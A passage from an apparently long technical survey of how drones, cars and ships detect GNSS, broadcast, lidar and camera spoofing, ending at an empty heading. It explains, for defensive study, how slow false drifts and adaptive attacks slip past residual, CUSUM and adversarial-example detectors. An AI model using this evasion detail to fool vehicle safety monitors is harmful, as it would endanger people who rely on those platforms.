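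Galileo is further along with its Signal Authentication Service (SAS), which encrypts the whole code of one signal. The steps are:

1. Before a journey, the receiver downloads short pieces of the code. Galileo has locked them with keys that OSNMA will release later.
2. During the journey, it records a few hundredths of a second of the signal.
3. It waits for the OSNMA key and unlocks the matching piece of code.
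4. It looks for a correlation peak between that code and the recording. A peak gives it an authenticated distance to the satellite.

A receiver doesn't have to store a secret key or stay constantly connected to the internet. In one example from Fernandez-Hernandez, a receiver downloads enough code for two hours of checks, one every 30 seconds.

Two Galileo satellites have encrypted the signal permanently since December 2025. On 16 September 2026, five satellites transmitted it for two hours, and receivers in Norway and the Netherlands calculated their positions from it. ESA's *Galileo's first civil authenticated position fix under spoofing conditions* (2026) describes this as the service's first real-world positioning. The Norwegian receivers were at Jammertest, where the organisers were broadcasting false signals. Validation of the service is due in 2027.

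Both Galileo services prove a signal's origin only after a delay. A drone flying at 20 metres per second travels 600 metres while it waits 30 seconds for a key. It has to rely on other checks in the meantime, and it may already have acted on a false position by the time authentication fails.

### Replayed signals and the need for a good clock

None of these methods stops a replay attack, because the copied signal contains the right code, markers and tags. The main sign of a replay is its delay.

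Suppose an adversary's transmitter 3 km from a receiver rebroadcasts everything its own antenna receives. The trip from the transmitter to the receiver delays every satellite's signal by the same 10 microseconds, which the receiver cannot distinguish from an error in its own clock. It therefore adjusts its clock by 10 microseconds and reports the position of the adversary's antenna, which is consistent with all the measured distances.

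A more capable adversary can delay each satellite's signal by a different amount to choose the false position. Psiaki and Humphreys point out that the adversary still can't make any signal arrive early, which limits the possible combinations of false position and false time. For example, to make a receiver appear 1 km closer to a satellite near the horizon, the adversary would have to shift the receiver's clock by about 3.3 microseconds, the time light takes to travel 1 km.

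A receiver with an independent clock can detect such a shift, but the clock must be far more accurate than the five minutes OSNMA requires, which only has to prevent the use of expired keys. A cheap quartz clock that is wrong by one part in a million drifts by 10 microseconds in 10 seconds. A small atomic clock accurate to one part in ten billion would take more than a day to drift that far. The receiver can correct for a steady drift, but a quartz clock's drift varies with temperature. Setting the clock over the internet doesn't help much, because network delays often vary by milliseconds.

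The receiver can also search for an earlier copy of each signal, as the prototype SAS receiver does, but the search fails if a building is blocking the original.

### What platforms broadcast about themselves

Aircraft, ships, drones and cars broadcast their own positions so that others can avoid or identify them. A platform must judge whether these broadcasts are true, as it must with satellite signals. An adversary could fake broadcasts from an aircraft that doesn't exist, or give a real drone a false identity.

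Aircraft send Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast (ADS-B) messages, and ships send AIS messages. Neither kind is signed in 2026, so anyone with a suitable transmitter can imitate them. Both systems date from a time when designers worried more about range and reliability than forgery. An ADS-B message has 112 bits and an AIS position report has 168, so a 512-bit signature would be more than three times as long as either. Delayed key release would need fewer bits, but aviation and shipping authorities would still have to upgrade equipment worldwide and agree on who issues the keys.

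Remote ID is the equivalent for drones. A drone broadcasts its identity, position and speed over Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, along with the location of its operator or take-off point. The main technical standard has room for authentication data, but neither US nor EU rules require drones to sign their messages, so a police officer who receives a message generally has no cryptographic proof of which drone sent it.

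A car may broadcast safety messages giving its position, speed and braking up to ten times a second, and both the US and European standards require these messages to be digitally signed. Each car holds certificates, which are statements signed by a recognised authority that a particular public key belongs to an approved vehicle. The receiving car checks the certificate and then the signature. Few cars send these messages yet, so a driverless car still receives none from most of the vehicles around it.

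### Checking a claim by its arrival time

Ground stations can test an unsigned position report because radio waves travel at a known speed. If several stations receive the same message, the closest one receives it first. They don't know exactly when the sender transmitted it, but that unknown time cancels out when they subtract one arrival time from another:

difference in arrival time = difference in distance from the sender ÷ speed of light

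If an aircraft claims to be halfway between two stations 60 km apart, its message should reach both at the same time. If the transmitter is actually next to one of the stations, the message will reach the other 200 microseconds later, which shows that the claim is false.

Two stations can disprove a claimed position, but they can't locate the sender, since many places would give the same difference in arrival time. Three stations are usually enough to find a ship's position on the surface, and four to find an aircraft's position and height. Air traffic control already uses this method, called multilateration, to track aircraft. An adversary would have to send each station a separately timed signal to defeat it, which becomes harder with every station added.

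The stations need closely matched clocks, because an error of a tenth of a microsecond shifts a measured distance by 30 metres. Many take their time from GNSS, so a spoofer near a station could disturb the check. Coverage is also limited, because ships far out at sea are beyond the range of coastal stations, and a low-flying drone's Wi-Fi or Bluetooth signal may reach only one receiver.

A failed check doesn't show who is at fault, since the aircraft may be broadcasting a false position it received from GPS. Aircraft broadcasts depend so heavily on satellite navigation that services such as GPSJAM use them to map interference (Barodzka, 2026, *ADS-B Data Analysis for GNSS Interference Mapping*). A passed check confirms where the transmitter is, but the transmitter can still broadcast a false identity.

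### When an authorised sender lies

A valid signature shows that someone with an approved key sent the message and that nobody changed it afterwards. The contents may still be false. A car's owner could tamper with its sensors, or an intruder could take over its computer and use the keys stored there. A car that nobody has tampered with would also sign a false position if its GPS receiver were spoofed.

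Privacy protection makes the problem worse. A car that always used the same certificate would be easy to track, so vehicle networks give each car a set of temporary ones. The main US design provides 20 a week. An attacker could use several of a car's certificates at once to fake a small traffic jam, with a valid signature on every message.

Receiving cars therefore look for implausible messages, which engineers call misbehaviour detection. Typical signs are:

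- a sender that claims to be farther away than its radio could reach;
- a vehicle that appears suddenly at close range without having approached;
- a position that changes by more than the claimed speed allows;
- two vehicles that claim to occupy the same space.

The speed check shows how these rules can catch a sudden false jump but miss a gradual drift. A car travelling at 15 metres per second and sending ten messages a second moves 1.5 metres between messages, so a jump of 40 metres is easy to catch. But a false drift of 20 centimetres per message is well within ordinary GPS error, and it adds up to 20 metres after 10 seconds. A rule strict enough to catch that drift between consecutive messages would also flag legitimate cars whose GPS is poor among tall buildings. Comparing positions over a longer period helps, provided the car's claimed speed doesn't include the same drift.

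A car that finds a suspicious message can ignore it and send a report to a central authority. The authority compares reports from many vehicles and can revoke the sender's certificates, so that other cars stop accepting its messages. An attacker's car can also file false reports, and if it uses several certificates, its reports can appear to come from several cars. In the US design, the authority can find out which certificates belong to the same car, but only with the cooperation of separate organisations, so that no single organisation can track drivers. This process is too slow to help a car that receives a false warning of an accident ahead and has to decide within a second or two whether to brake.

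## Checking sensors against each other and against the laws of motion

A car or drone can check a suspicious report immediately, without waiting for an outside authority to investigate, by comparing it with readings from its own sensors and with the ways the vehicle can move. A drone that was flying north at 10 metres per second a moment ago can't now be 200 metres to the east, even if the signal that puts it there is strong, undistorted and correctly signed.

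### The Kalman filter and its residual

Most platforms already make this comparison as part of ordinary navigation, using a Kalman filter. This is a calculation that combines a prediction with what the sensors report, giving more weight to whichever is usually more accurate. It repeats two steps. For position along a straight line, they are:

predicted position = last estimate + velocity × time elapsed

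new estimate = predicted position + gain × (reported position − predicted position)

The difference in brackets is the residual. The gain is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far the filter moves from its prediction towards the report. A full filter does the same for velocity, orientation and other quantities at once.

The filter also calculates how large its errors are likely to be, which gives the residual an expected spread. Suppose the prediction's error has a standard deviation (roughly, its typical size) of 1.2 m and the GPS error has one of 1.6 m. If the two errors are independent, their squares add up:

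1.2² + 1.6² = 1.44 + 2.56 = 4 = 2²

The residual's standard deviation is therefore 2 m. A residual of 3 m would be ordinary, but one of 12 m would be very unusual. The gain is the prediction's share of the total variance, 1.44 ÷ 4 = 0.36, so the filter moves its estimate 36% of the way from the prediction to the measurement.

The expected spread widens when the prediction is less certain, for example after a minute in a tunnel. This prevents a false alarm when GPS returns and the position jumps, but it also lets a false signal stray further from the prediction without being detected.

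### Testing one residual or many

The chi-square test checks each reading separately. It divides the residual by its standard deviation, squares the result and raises an alarm if it exceeds a threshold. A threshold of 9 raises an alarm at three standard deviations. If a platform measures several quantities, such as position north and east, the test adds the squared results after allowing for any correlation. The drone autopilot PX4 uses a similar test, as Jung and Yoon (2025) describe in *Neutralization of IMU-Based GPS Spoofing Detection*.

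The chi-square test has no memory, so a small error that persists for an hour looks no worse to it than one that lasts a second. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, keeps a running total instead:

new total = old total + residual (in standard deviations) − allowance

If the total falls below zero, the detector resets it to zero. If it passes a limit, the detector raises an alarm. The allowance stops ordinary noise from building up in the total. This version checks for shifts in one direction, and a second total can check for shifts in the other.

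Suppose the residual has a standard deviation of 2 m and a false signal adds a steady 1 m to it. An alarm set at three standard deviations goes off when the residual exceeds 6 m in either direction. Genuine readings trigger it about once in 370. The false signal raises the chance only to about 1 in 155, so the detector takes about 155 readings on average to detect it.

With a CUSUM that has an allowance of 0.25 and a limit of 8, the false signal adds 0.5 standard deviations to each reading and the allowance subtracts 0.25, so the total rises by an average of 0.25 per reading. At that rate, it would reach the limit in 32 readings. The true average is about 29, mainly because resetting the total to zero whenever it falls below zero discards some of the negative noise.

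| Detector | Readings to catch the false signal | Readings between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Single reading, both directions | 155 | 370 |
| Single reading, one direction | 161 | 740 |
| CUSUM, one direction | 29 | 740 |
| CUSUM, both directions | 29 | 370 |

The one-directional CUSUM raises half as many false alarms as the ordinary three-standard-deviation alarm, but only because it checks for shifts in one direction instead of two. When both detectors cover the same directions, they raise about the same number of false alarms, and the CUSUM is more than five times as fast. With one reading per second, it detects a shift in about half a minute instead of two and a half minutes.

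The CUSUM's advantage applies to small, persistent shifts. If the false position jumps by 10 m, the single-reading alarm almost always catches it immediately, while the CUSUM usually needs a second reading. A platform can run both tests.

These figures also assume that each residual is independent of the previous one. Real GPS errors can persist, for example beside a tall building, and a run of errors in one direction can push the total to the alarm threshold without an attack. Porter, Joshi and colleagues (2018) note in *Simulation and Real-World Evaluation of Attack Detection Schemes* that, in simulations, assuming independence led to consistent errors in the calculated false alarm rate.

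### Why a slow attack is harder to catch

The filter corrects its estimate towards every report it accepts, including false ones. Suppose the false position moves 1 m away from the true one and stays there. The first residual is 1 m. The filter moves its estimate by 36% of that, which leaves a residual of 0.64 m at the next reading, then 0.41 m, then 0.26 m. After ten corrections, the residual is only about 1 cm, which leaves the detector almost nothing to measure even though the platform's estimate is now about 1 m wrong.

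The false position has to move another 0.36 m away at every reading to keep the residual 1 m off, as in the worked example. The platform's estimate is about 10 m wrong by the time the CUSUM raises an alarm, and about 56 m wrong by the time the single-reading alarm goes off.

A slower drift can cause a larger position error before the alarm. At 0.1 m per reading, the residual settles at 0.14 standard deviations, which is less than the CUSUM's allowance. The total keeps falling back towards zero, so an alarm takes about 190 readings on average. By then the position is wrong by about 19 m, nearly twice the error in the faster attack.

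Many real filters are more vulnerable than this simple one because they also estimate velocity from GPS. They can mistake a steady false drift for real velocity, and the residual then returns almost to zero. The slow attack on the White Rose of Drachs exploited a similar ambiguity, since an ocean current could have caused the same drift.

### Measuring the worst unseen deviation

In the strictest kind of stealthy attack, the attacker knows the platform's model, the test and the threshold, and stays below the threshold even if the defender changes any of them. The detection rate against this attacker is zero by definition, so it can't show which detector is better.

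In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016) proposed measuring detectors differently, by how far an undetected attacker can push the system in a given time. They plot this deviation against the average time between false alarms. Of two detectors with equally frequent false alarms, the better one allows less deviation.

The two detectors in the worked example differ greatly on this measure. A false report can differ from the prediction by up to 6 m without triggering the single-reading alarm, and each one can pull the estimate 2.2 m further off. With the CUSUM, the total soon reaches its limit, and after that each report can add only the allowance, which pulls the estimate by 0.18 m. Over 60 readings, the worst case is about 130 m for the single-reading alarm and about 17 m for the CUSUM.

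Urbina and colleagues tested the idea in a room-sized water treatment plant, using the same kind of residual as in a vehicle. In one experiment, the attacker falsified a tank's level sensor to make the tank overflow, which required the water to rise 0.3 m above the reported level. The researchers ran 20 undetected attacks, averaging 40 minutes each. The single-reading test prevented an overflow only with thresholds so low that they caused many false alarms. A CUSUM prevented it with about one false alarm every 170 minutes.

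The quality of the prediction also mattered. In another part of the plant, a simple model of the water's acidity had caught every ordinary attack the researchers tried. When they switched to stealthy attacks, a more complex version of that model let the acidity reach a harmful level in under three minutes. The best model delayed this to more than five minutes, but none could prevent it indefinitely. Good results against ordinary attacks were therefore weak evidence of how the models would perform in the worst case.

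*Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) calculated upper bounds on the deviation that attacks can cause without raising an alarm. With two measured quantities and false alarm rates of 1% to 10%, the bound for the chi-square test was at least twice the bound for CUSUM.

*Model-based Randomness Monitor for Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (2020) adds a check on whether the residuals still look random. Genuine residuals fall on both sides of zero, while an attacker who wants to do the most damage keeps pushing them to one side. To avoid detection by the monitor, the attacker must also push in the opposite direction, which undoes part of the damage. R. V. Jones similarly advised looking at how data vary as well as at their average.

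Another option is to add a second detector that works differently. Anand, Nguyen and Pappas (2026) tested this in *Attack Detection using Time Series Foundation Models*. Their second detector uses TimesFM, a Google model trained to predict the next values in many kinds of data, which needs no training on the system it protects. In a simulation of a weight on a spring, an attacker who had to evade only the conventional detector shifted the estimate by 0.637 units. An attacker who had to evade both, and could query the second one, shifted it by 0.007 units. This 91-fold reduction comes from only ten trials on a very simple system, and the attacker had only 20 rounds to refine each attack.

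The TimesFM detector also did better against a replay attack in the same simulation. Both detectors missed the attack for about the first 20 steps and raised alarms around the time the recording began to repeat. The conventional detector stopped raising alarms after three steps, while the TimesFM detector continued. The TimesFM detector also had a lower false alarm rate in normal operation, 0.5% compared with 2.8%.

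None of these tests helps against an attacker who controls all the sensors and actuators (the parts that carry out commands, such as motors and valves). Urbina and colleagues point out that such an attacker can feed the detector the expected readings while steering the system anywhere. A cross-check is therefore more useful the harder it is to deceive both sensors at once.

### Inertial sensors and their drift

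The usual sensor for a cross-check is the inertial measurement unit, whose accelerometers and gyroscopes measure acceleration and rotation. It doesn't use radio signals, so a GPS spoofer can't change its readings directly. The platform starts from a known point and adds up the accelerations to get its velocity, then adds up the velocities to get its position.

The weakness of this method is that small errors add up too. If an accelerometer reads slightly too high or too low by a constant amount, the position error is:

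position error = ½ × accelerometer error × time²

An accelerometer error of 0.01 metres per second squared, about a thousandth of gravity, makes the calculated position wrong by 0.5 m after 10 seconds, 18 m after a minute and 1.8 km after ten minutes. GPS errors don't accumulate in this way, which is why platforms combine GPS with inertial sensors. Because inertial errors start small, these sensors are very good at exposing a sudden false jump in the GPS position, but a slow false drift can look like their own error.

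Other sensors limit the drift. A car's wheel sensors measure speed directly, so a 1% error puts the position off by 10 m after a kilometre, however long the journey takes. Cameras can measure movement by following features from frame to frame. *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (Aldeen, Irfan and colleagues, 2026) notes that camera estimates also drift over long distances and get worse in poor light, rain, fog or glare. Matching the camera image to a detailed map avoids the drift, but the maps are expensive and need frequent updates.

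Inertial checks also make spoofing harder, because the false signal has to match the small, irregular motions of the real vehicle, such as a drone's response to gusts, and a distant spoofer can follow these only imperfectly. Aldeen and colleagues describe a 2024 inertial monitor by Kujur, Khanafseh and Pervan that accumulates the resulting discrepancies. It can detect slow deviations of a few centimetres within 60 seconds.

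Even so, attackers can defeat inertial cross-checks. Jung and Yoon tested an attack using PX4 and found that it could inject false positions undetected by the inertial check. The attack requires physical access to the vehicle, so guarding a drone and inspecting it before a flight is a partial defence. Aldeen and colleagues also cite FusionRipper, a 2020 attack that manipulated the combined position in self-driving software without triggering its internal consistency checks. Combining GPS with other sensors helps most when the platform can still identify which sensors disagree.

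### Detectors that learn normal motion

To use a Kalman filter, an engineer has to describe how the vehicle moves and how large each sensor's errors are. A neural network can instead learn this from recorded journeys, including patterns that are hard to put into equations. Several recent studies test whether neural networks detect spoofing better than Kalman filters.

In *Multimodal In-Vehicle Sensor Fusion for Cyber-Secured Autonomous Navigation* (2025), Rahman, Dasgupta and colleagues showed that a slow drift could mislead a car's navigation without triggering conventional alarms. They then trained a network to predict how far the car should have moved, using its speedometer, accelerometer and gyroscope, and compared the prediction with GPS. This method identified spoofing with 97.3% accuracy in field experiments. In *GPS-IDS* (2024), the fastest learned detector caught an attack on a road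 vehicle after 10 seconds, while a Kalman filter check took about 23.

Accuracy can hide the balance between false alarms and missed attacks. *High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports the two rates separately. Its detector tracks how the disagreement between GPS and the car's motion develops over time. On one dataset, it had a false alarm rate of 0.9% and missed 4.3% of the spoofed samples. On another, its false alarm rate was 3.2% and it missed 2.7%. A competing network missed 1.7% on the second dataset, but its false alarm rate was 6.8%.

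Researchers at East Texas A&M University tested learned detectors of GPS spoofing on a public dataset of 96 real drone flights, 42 normal and 54 with controlled spoofing (Harrison, 2026, *Researchers test AI to detect GPS spoofing in drones*). Some attacks gave the drone one fixed false location, and others gave it false coordinates that changed over time. The detectors used the drone's speed, direction and timing, but no GPS data.

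Of the eight models the team compared, the best had already learned general patterns from large collections of data recorded over time, like the TimesFM model in the spring simulation. One of them, Chronos, scored 97.5% when given ten consecutive readings. This score combines the share of abnormal sequences it detected with the share of its alerts that were correct, so it doesn't measure the false alarm rate.

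The researchers tested the detectors on 22 entire flights that they had kept out of training, which is a stricter test than training and testing on slices of the same recording. But 22 flights is a small sample, and short sequences from the same flight resemble one another. The team has so far run the detectors only on recorded data, not during a flight. Because the detectors use only motion data, they may not work until the drone has changed its behaviour in response to the false position.

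### Comparing what a car sees with what GPS reports

Aldeen and colleagues used a vision-language model, a neural network that handles both images and text, to check GPS data against camera images and motion-sensor readings from recorded drives. For each four-second period, the model receives up to 12 images from the front camera and a sentence describing the changes in speed, acceleration and turning rate. It decides whether the car is going straight, turning left, turning right or standing still. A separate program makes the same classification from GPS data, and a persistent disagreement raises an alarm.

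The researchers trained two such models on driving in Tokyo and tested them on recordings made with a different camera in Tuscaloosa, Alabama, where traffic drives on the other side of the road. Before this training, the models identified the car's movement correctly 23% to 32% of the time. Afterwards, both reached 95%. Without the camera images, accuracy fell to 82% and 86%, so the images helped, but the motion sensors supplied most of the information.

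The team then simulated three attacks by changing the GPS coordinates in the Tuscaloosa recordings:

| Simulated attack | Test cases | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| GPS shows a turn in the wrong direction | 10 turns | 10 by both models |
| GPS shows movement while the car stands still | 20 four-second periods | 20 by both models |
| GPS position freezes while the car drives on | 60 four-second periods | 56 by one model, 53 by the other |

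These results are promising, but they come from a small test of obvious contradictions. A simpler detector might have caught many of them, since a gyroscope can distinguish left turns from right and wheel sensors show whether a car is moving. For the last two attacks, the system first compares GPS speed with the car's own speed and uses the vision-language model only to confirm a disagreement. The study doesn't report how often genuine GPS signals trigger false alarms, and a model that misclassifies 5% of movements could cause some.

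The system isn't designed to catch a slow drift. If a GPS attack gradually moves a car into the next lane, the camera and GPS both show it going straight. Aldeen and colleagues suggest adding lane detection and matching the car's position to lane-level maps. They also say the system would withstand an attack on GPS and the camera together, but their tests assumed that nobody had tampered with the camera.

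Computing power is another obstacle. Each use of the model took about half a second on a data-centre processor and needed 14 to 16 GB of memory. To limit computation, the system runs the model only when the car's movement changes or the GPS data don't match the car's speed. The model therefore ran in only 14% of the periods tested, but a slow drift may not trigger it. The researchers propose also running it at regular intervals.

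### Physical watermarking

All the checks so far observe whatever motion happens to occur, and an attacker who knows the platform's model may be able to imitate the expected readings. Physical watermarking adds something the attacker doesn't know. The platform makes small random movements and checks that its sensors report them:

1. The controller adds a small random nudge to a steering or speed command and keeps a record of it.
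2. The filter includes the nudge in its prediction.
3. A genuine sensor reports the effect of the nudge, so the prediction and the report agree and the nudge cancels out of the residual.
4. A recording or an independent forgery doesn't contain the nudge, so the nudge shows up in the residual.
5. The detector multiplies each residual by the matching nudge and averages the results. The average should be close to zero if the sensor is genuine, and clearly different from zero if the nudge is missing.

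This works well against replay attacks, because an old recording contains old nudges. But the detector may need many readings. If the nudges shift the position by about 0.2 m and the residual has a standard deviation of 2 m, it takes around 900 readings before the missing nudges stand out from the noise by three standard deviations. That is 15 minutes at one reading per second. Larger nudges shorten the wait, but they make the ride rougher and waste energy. More precise sensors reduce the number of readings needed.

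Porter and colleagues tested watermarking, chi-square, CUSUM and a moving-average test on a Segway robot following a path. Their version of watermarking also checks whether the residual has its normal spread. In theory, an attack that passes both checks forever must have an average strength of zero. A real detector can't run forever before giving a result, so it uses a sliding window of recent readings and can miss brief attacks.

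In the comparison, an undetected attacker could cause a similar amount of deviation under watermarking as under the other tests. But watermarking consistently caught particular attacks that the others could not, including false readings designed to produce normal-looking residuals. The nudges did not reduce how accurately the robot followed its path.

A spoofer who tracks the platform closely enough could copy the nudges into the false signal. A false signal that adds a slow drift to the platform's real motion also preserves the nudges, so the defender has to rely on changes in the residual. Watermarking also can't show whether the scene in front of a sensor is genuine, since a camera pointed at a fake obstacle will register every nudge correctly.

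## Detecting false objects in camera, lidar and radar data

The way to detect a fake obstacle depends on the sensor that reports it. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their echoes:

distance = speed of light × echo time ÷ 2

Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their echoes, so an echo after 400 nanoseconds comes from an object 60 m away. Many such measurements form a three-dimensional point cloud, which software searches for clusters shaped like cars or people. Radar uses radio waves and gives a coarser picture, but it also measures speed, because movement shifts the frequency of the echo. A camera only records light, and a neural network trained on labelled pictures locates and classifies the objects in the image.

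An attacker can make an object appear, vanish or change class. A fake car may cause hard braking, and a hidden pedestrian may cause a collision. A wrong class can keep the system from predicting where an object will go. In an experiment on recorded traffic data, Zhang and colleagues switched the label of a nearby car to "motorcycle". After half a second, the tracking software discarded the car's history, and the system stopped predicting its path.

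### Randomised pulses

Echoes are easy to fake when a lidar fires at regular intervals, because an attacker can time a pulse to arrive when a real echo from a chosen distance would. Newer lidars therefore vary the timing at random. Some also send pulses in pairs with a random gap and accept only echoes with the same gap, a technique called pulse fingerprinting.

*LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New Gen*, a 2024 study, measured attacks on nine popular lidars from older and newer generations. Random timing and fingerprinting were effective against fake objects, according to IoT World Today's *Self-Driving Tech Vulnerable to Attack, Study Finds*, but attackers could still use lasers to hide real objects from both generations.

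Hiding an object is easier than creating a fake one because the attacker doesn't have to place points at chosen distances. A lidar usually keeps only the strongest pulse it receives, so an attacker can hide a pedestrian by flooding the receiver with pulses stronger than the true echo, which scatters the pedestrian's points to random distances. Flooding also weakens fingerprinting, because some of the many false pulses will have the expected gap between them by chance.

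Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues (2026), in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit*, describe a lidar chip designed to make chance matches rarer. It varies the relative strength of the two pulses as well as the gap, and accepts a pair only if both are close to what it sent:

|measured gap − sent gap| ≤ time tolerance

|measured strength ratio − sent strength ratio| ≤ ratio tolerance

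A dark or distant target weakens both pulses by the same factor, so a genuine echo keeps its ratio.

The researchers tested the idea on a pedestrian target 40 m away. Under attack, the lidar measured the distance correctly 73% of the time with the double check and never without it. However, the team scanned the scene twice at different laser strengths and applied the strength check to the data afterwards, so the chip didn't do the checking during the attack. They worked indoors and tried only one kind of attack. They note that an attacker who relays the lidar's own pulses would require another defence, for the same reason that replay defeats authentication in satellite navigation.

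Another type of lidar sends a continuous beam of changing frequency and responds mainly to light that matches that beam. This gives some protection against false signals, but Nonaka and colleagues say the high cost limits its use in cars.

Radar makers can also randomise their signals. An attacker may work out the pattern from a few transmissions and predict the next one, so Zhang and colleagues list random frequency patterns among the defences. Random patterns don't help against a tag made to reflect the radar's own signal in a misleading way. The radar attacks in their survey mostly target systems that rely on radar alone, so they provide little evidence about cars that also have cameras.

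### Inspecting the raw waveform

A detector that receives only the finished point cloud can raise an alarm, but it can't restore an echo that the lidar has already discarded. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (Yoshida, Sato and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the waveform, the full record of how much light arrived at each moment. A lidar normally discards this record after picking out the strongest peak. The waveform usually still contains a pedestrian's echo, though the echo is weaker than the false pulses.

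PULSAR-Net detects false lidar pulses by comparing what different receivers record, since many modern lidars fire several lasers at once. An attacker's beam spreads wider than the lidar, so all the receivers record the same false pulses at the same time. True echoes differ between receivers because each laser hits a different part of the scene. A neural network marks the pulses that look false, and the lidar then picks the strongest peak among the rest.

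A simpler approach is to average the waveforms and subtract the average from each one. In simulated attacks, this recovered less than half of the points because it left traces of the false pulses and weakened true echoes. PULSAR-Net recovered 83% to 90% when at least four lasers fired together.

The team then attacked a real lidar that it had built with a major manufacturer to output waveforms. The network, trained only on simulated attacks, helped object-detection software find 92% of the hidden vehicles when the lidar was stationary and 73% in driving tests at up to 30.5 km/h. The driving figure is harder to interpret because the team couldn't repeat the same drives without an attack to see how many of those vehicles the software would normally have found.

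PULSAR-Net processes about 32 scans a second on a powerful graphics card, which is fast enough for driving software that typically handles 10 to 20. A bigger obstacle to using it is that most lidars on sale don't give other software access to their waveforms.

### Shadows and other physical checks

Some checks need only the ordinary point cloud. A solid car blocks the laser, so the area behind it should contain no points. If the point cloud shows road surface directly behind a detected car, the detection is probably false. An unexplained empty area may indicate a hidden object, although lidar also gets no echo from open sky and often none from very dark surfaces.

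A detector can also check whether an object produces the right number of lidar points for its distance. A car 10 m away takes up about nine times as much of the lidar's view as the same car at 30 m, so it should produce roughly nine times as many points. Another check is to follow the object from scan to scan. Real cars don't disappear and reappear or jump sideways, but a laser attacker may struggle to keep a fake car steady. Zhang and colleagues think these consistency checks work best outdoors, where there are many things to compare.

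Physical checks are weaker against deception that uses real objects. A cardboard box in the road and a full-size military decoy both cast proper shadows. Mirrors are even harder to handle. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) describes how they can hide real objects from lidar or create fake ones whose points fit together in space. The reflected light also carries the right fingerprint, because it comes from the lidar's own laser.

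### When the target is the vehicle's position

Many robots and some driverless cars also use lidar to work out where they are, through simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM). The software shifts and turns each new scan until it lines up with earlier ones. The size of that shift shows how far the vehicle has moved.

Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) explain in *D-SLAMSpoof* why defences for object detection don't protect scan matching. Those defences check whether a detected car or pedestrian is real, but scan matching uses points whether or not they belong to a recognised object. A false stretch of wall can therefore misalign the scans without looking like a car. Waveform inspection could remove the false points, but it needs data that most commercial lidars don't provide. General fault monitors may detect that something is wrong, but they don't correct the position.

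Nagata and colleagues found that false lidar points shaped to mislead the software's matching can cause large position errors even in places full of buildings and corners. Engineers had assumed such places were fairly safe because they give the software plenty of true points to match. In simulations on a university campus, the false points caused a position error of at least 3 m in 87% of trials, averaged over three SLAM programs, compared with 23% for an older attack. In a real indoor test, the success rate was close to 100%. Earlier work cited in the study found that an error of 0.29 m could be enough to take a car out of its lane on an ordinary road.

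Their defence, ISD-SLAM, compares the lidar-based movement with dead reckoning from inertial sensors or wheel sensors. It resembles the residual tests for GPS, but combines two kinds of disagreement:

suspicion = w × direction error + (1 − w) × speed error

The weight w is between 0 and 1, and the designers choose it and the alarm threshold in advance using simulated attacks. After an alarm, ISD-SLAM:

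1. discards the SLAM position and switches to dead reckoning;
2. restarts SLAM when the attack ends, so that old errors don't carry over;
3. joins the new track to the old one, assuming that the vehicle kept a constant velocity in between.

The researchers tuned the detector on one simulated course and tested it on others. In those tests, 96% of its alarms were correct (precision), and it caught 97% of the cases it should have (recall). Switching to dead reckoning stopped the sharp growth in position error that occurred without the defence.

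These results are good, but they come entirely from simulation. The real-world trials tested only the attack, not the defence. Precision would also be lower on roads where attacks are rarer. The researchers say that choosing the weights for an unfamiliar route remains hard. They designed ISD-SLAM to stop abrupt errors, and a slow false drift would probably be harder to catch, as it is with GPS.

### Adversarial patterns on cameras

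A neural network can misinterpret an image even when the camera has captured the scene accurately. An adversarial pattern is a sticker, print or projection designed to cause such a mistake. On a stop sign, it may look like graffiti to a person but cause the network to classify the sign as something else or miss it altogether.

Such patterns are harder to use on a road than in a laboratory because the camera's view changes with distance, angle and light. Many attacks also assume that the attacker knows the network's inner workings, including 20 of the 29 attacks on visual perception listed in *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). Fifteen of the 29 alter the digital image instead of anything in the real world.

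Detectors look for different signs of trouble:

- **Unusual data.** A detector examines the image, or the activity inside the network, for features that rarely occur with ordinary pictures.
- **Unstable answers.** It blurs, compresses or crops the image and checks whether the network still gives the same answer. An adversarial pattern often depends on fine detail that these changes destroy.
- **Missing context.** It checks whether the object makes sense in its surroundings and from one frame to the next. A stop sign in the middle of a motorway lane, visible in only one frame, is suspicious.

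Another approach offers a mathematical guarantee against small patches. The system masks one part of the picture at a time and compares the network's answers. If the masks are large enough, at least one hides the patch completely. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the method, but only for patches up to a chosen size. The network also has to process each picture many times.

### Why detectors fail against an informed attacker

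In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors and defeated all of them. An attacker normally adjusts a picture until the classifier makes a mistake. Carlini and Wagner kept adjusting until the detector also accepted the picture. The detectors relied on side effects of particular attacks, and an attacker could remove those side effects. A detector that added randomness to the network held up best, but it made the attack harder without preventing it.

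Tramèr offered a deeper explanation in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2022). Suppose a detector reliably catches every misleading change up to some size ε. Someone could then use it to build a classifier that resists changes up to ε/2:

1. Take a picture that an attacker may have altered by up to ε/2.
2. Search every picture within ε/2 of it for one that the detector accepts. The unaltered original is among them, so the search will find something.
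3. Use the classifier's answer for the picture that the search found. This picture is within ε of the original, so if the answer were wrong, the detector would have rejected it.

The search would take far too long to be practical, but it shows that anyone who claims to have a reliable detector is also claiming, in effect, to have solved much of robust classification, a problem researchers have struggled with for years. Tramèr applied this test to 13 published detectors. For 11 of them, the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. The most likely explanation is that the designers hadn't tested their detectors against strong enough attacks.

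Commercial lidar products already used pulse fingerprinting when a 2025 study, cited by Nonaka and colleagues, defeated it with an attack adapted to it. A 2025 survey by Zhang and colleagues still describes adaptive attacks as a significant challenge for hardened neural networks, many of which have no guarantee of robustness.

Tramèr's result doesn't rule out detectors that have information the attacker can't alter or predict, such as a random value chosen for each laser pulse or a reading from another sensor.

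### Does combining sensors solve the problem?

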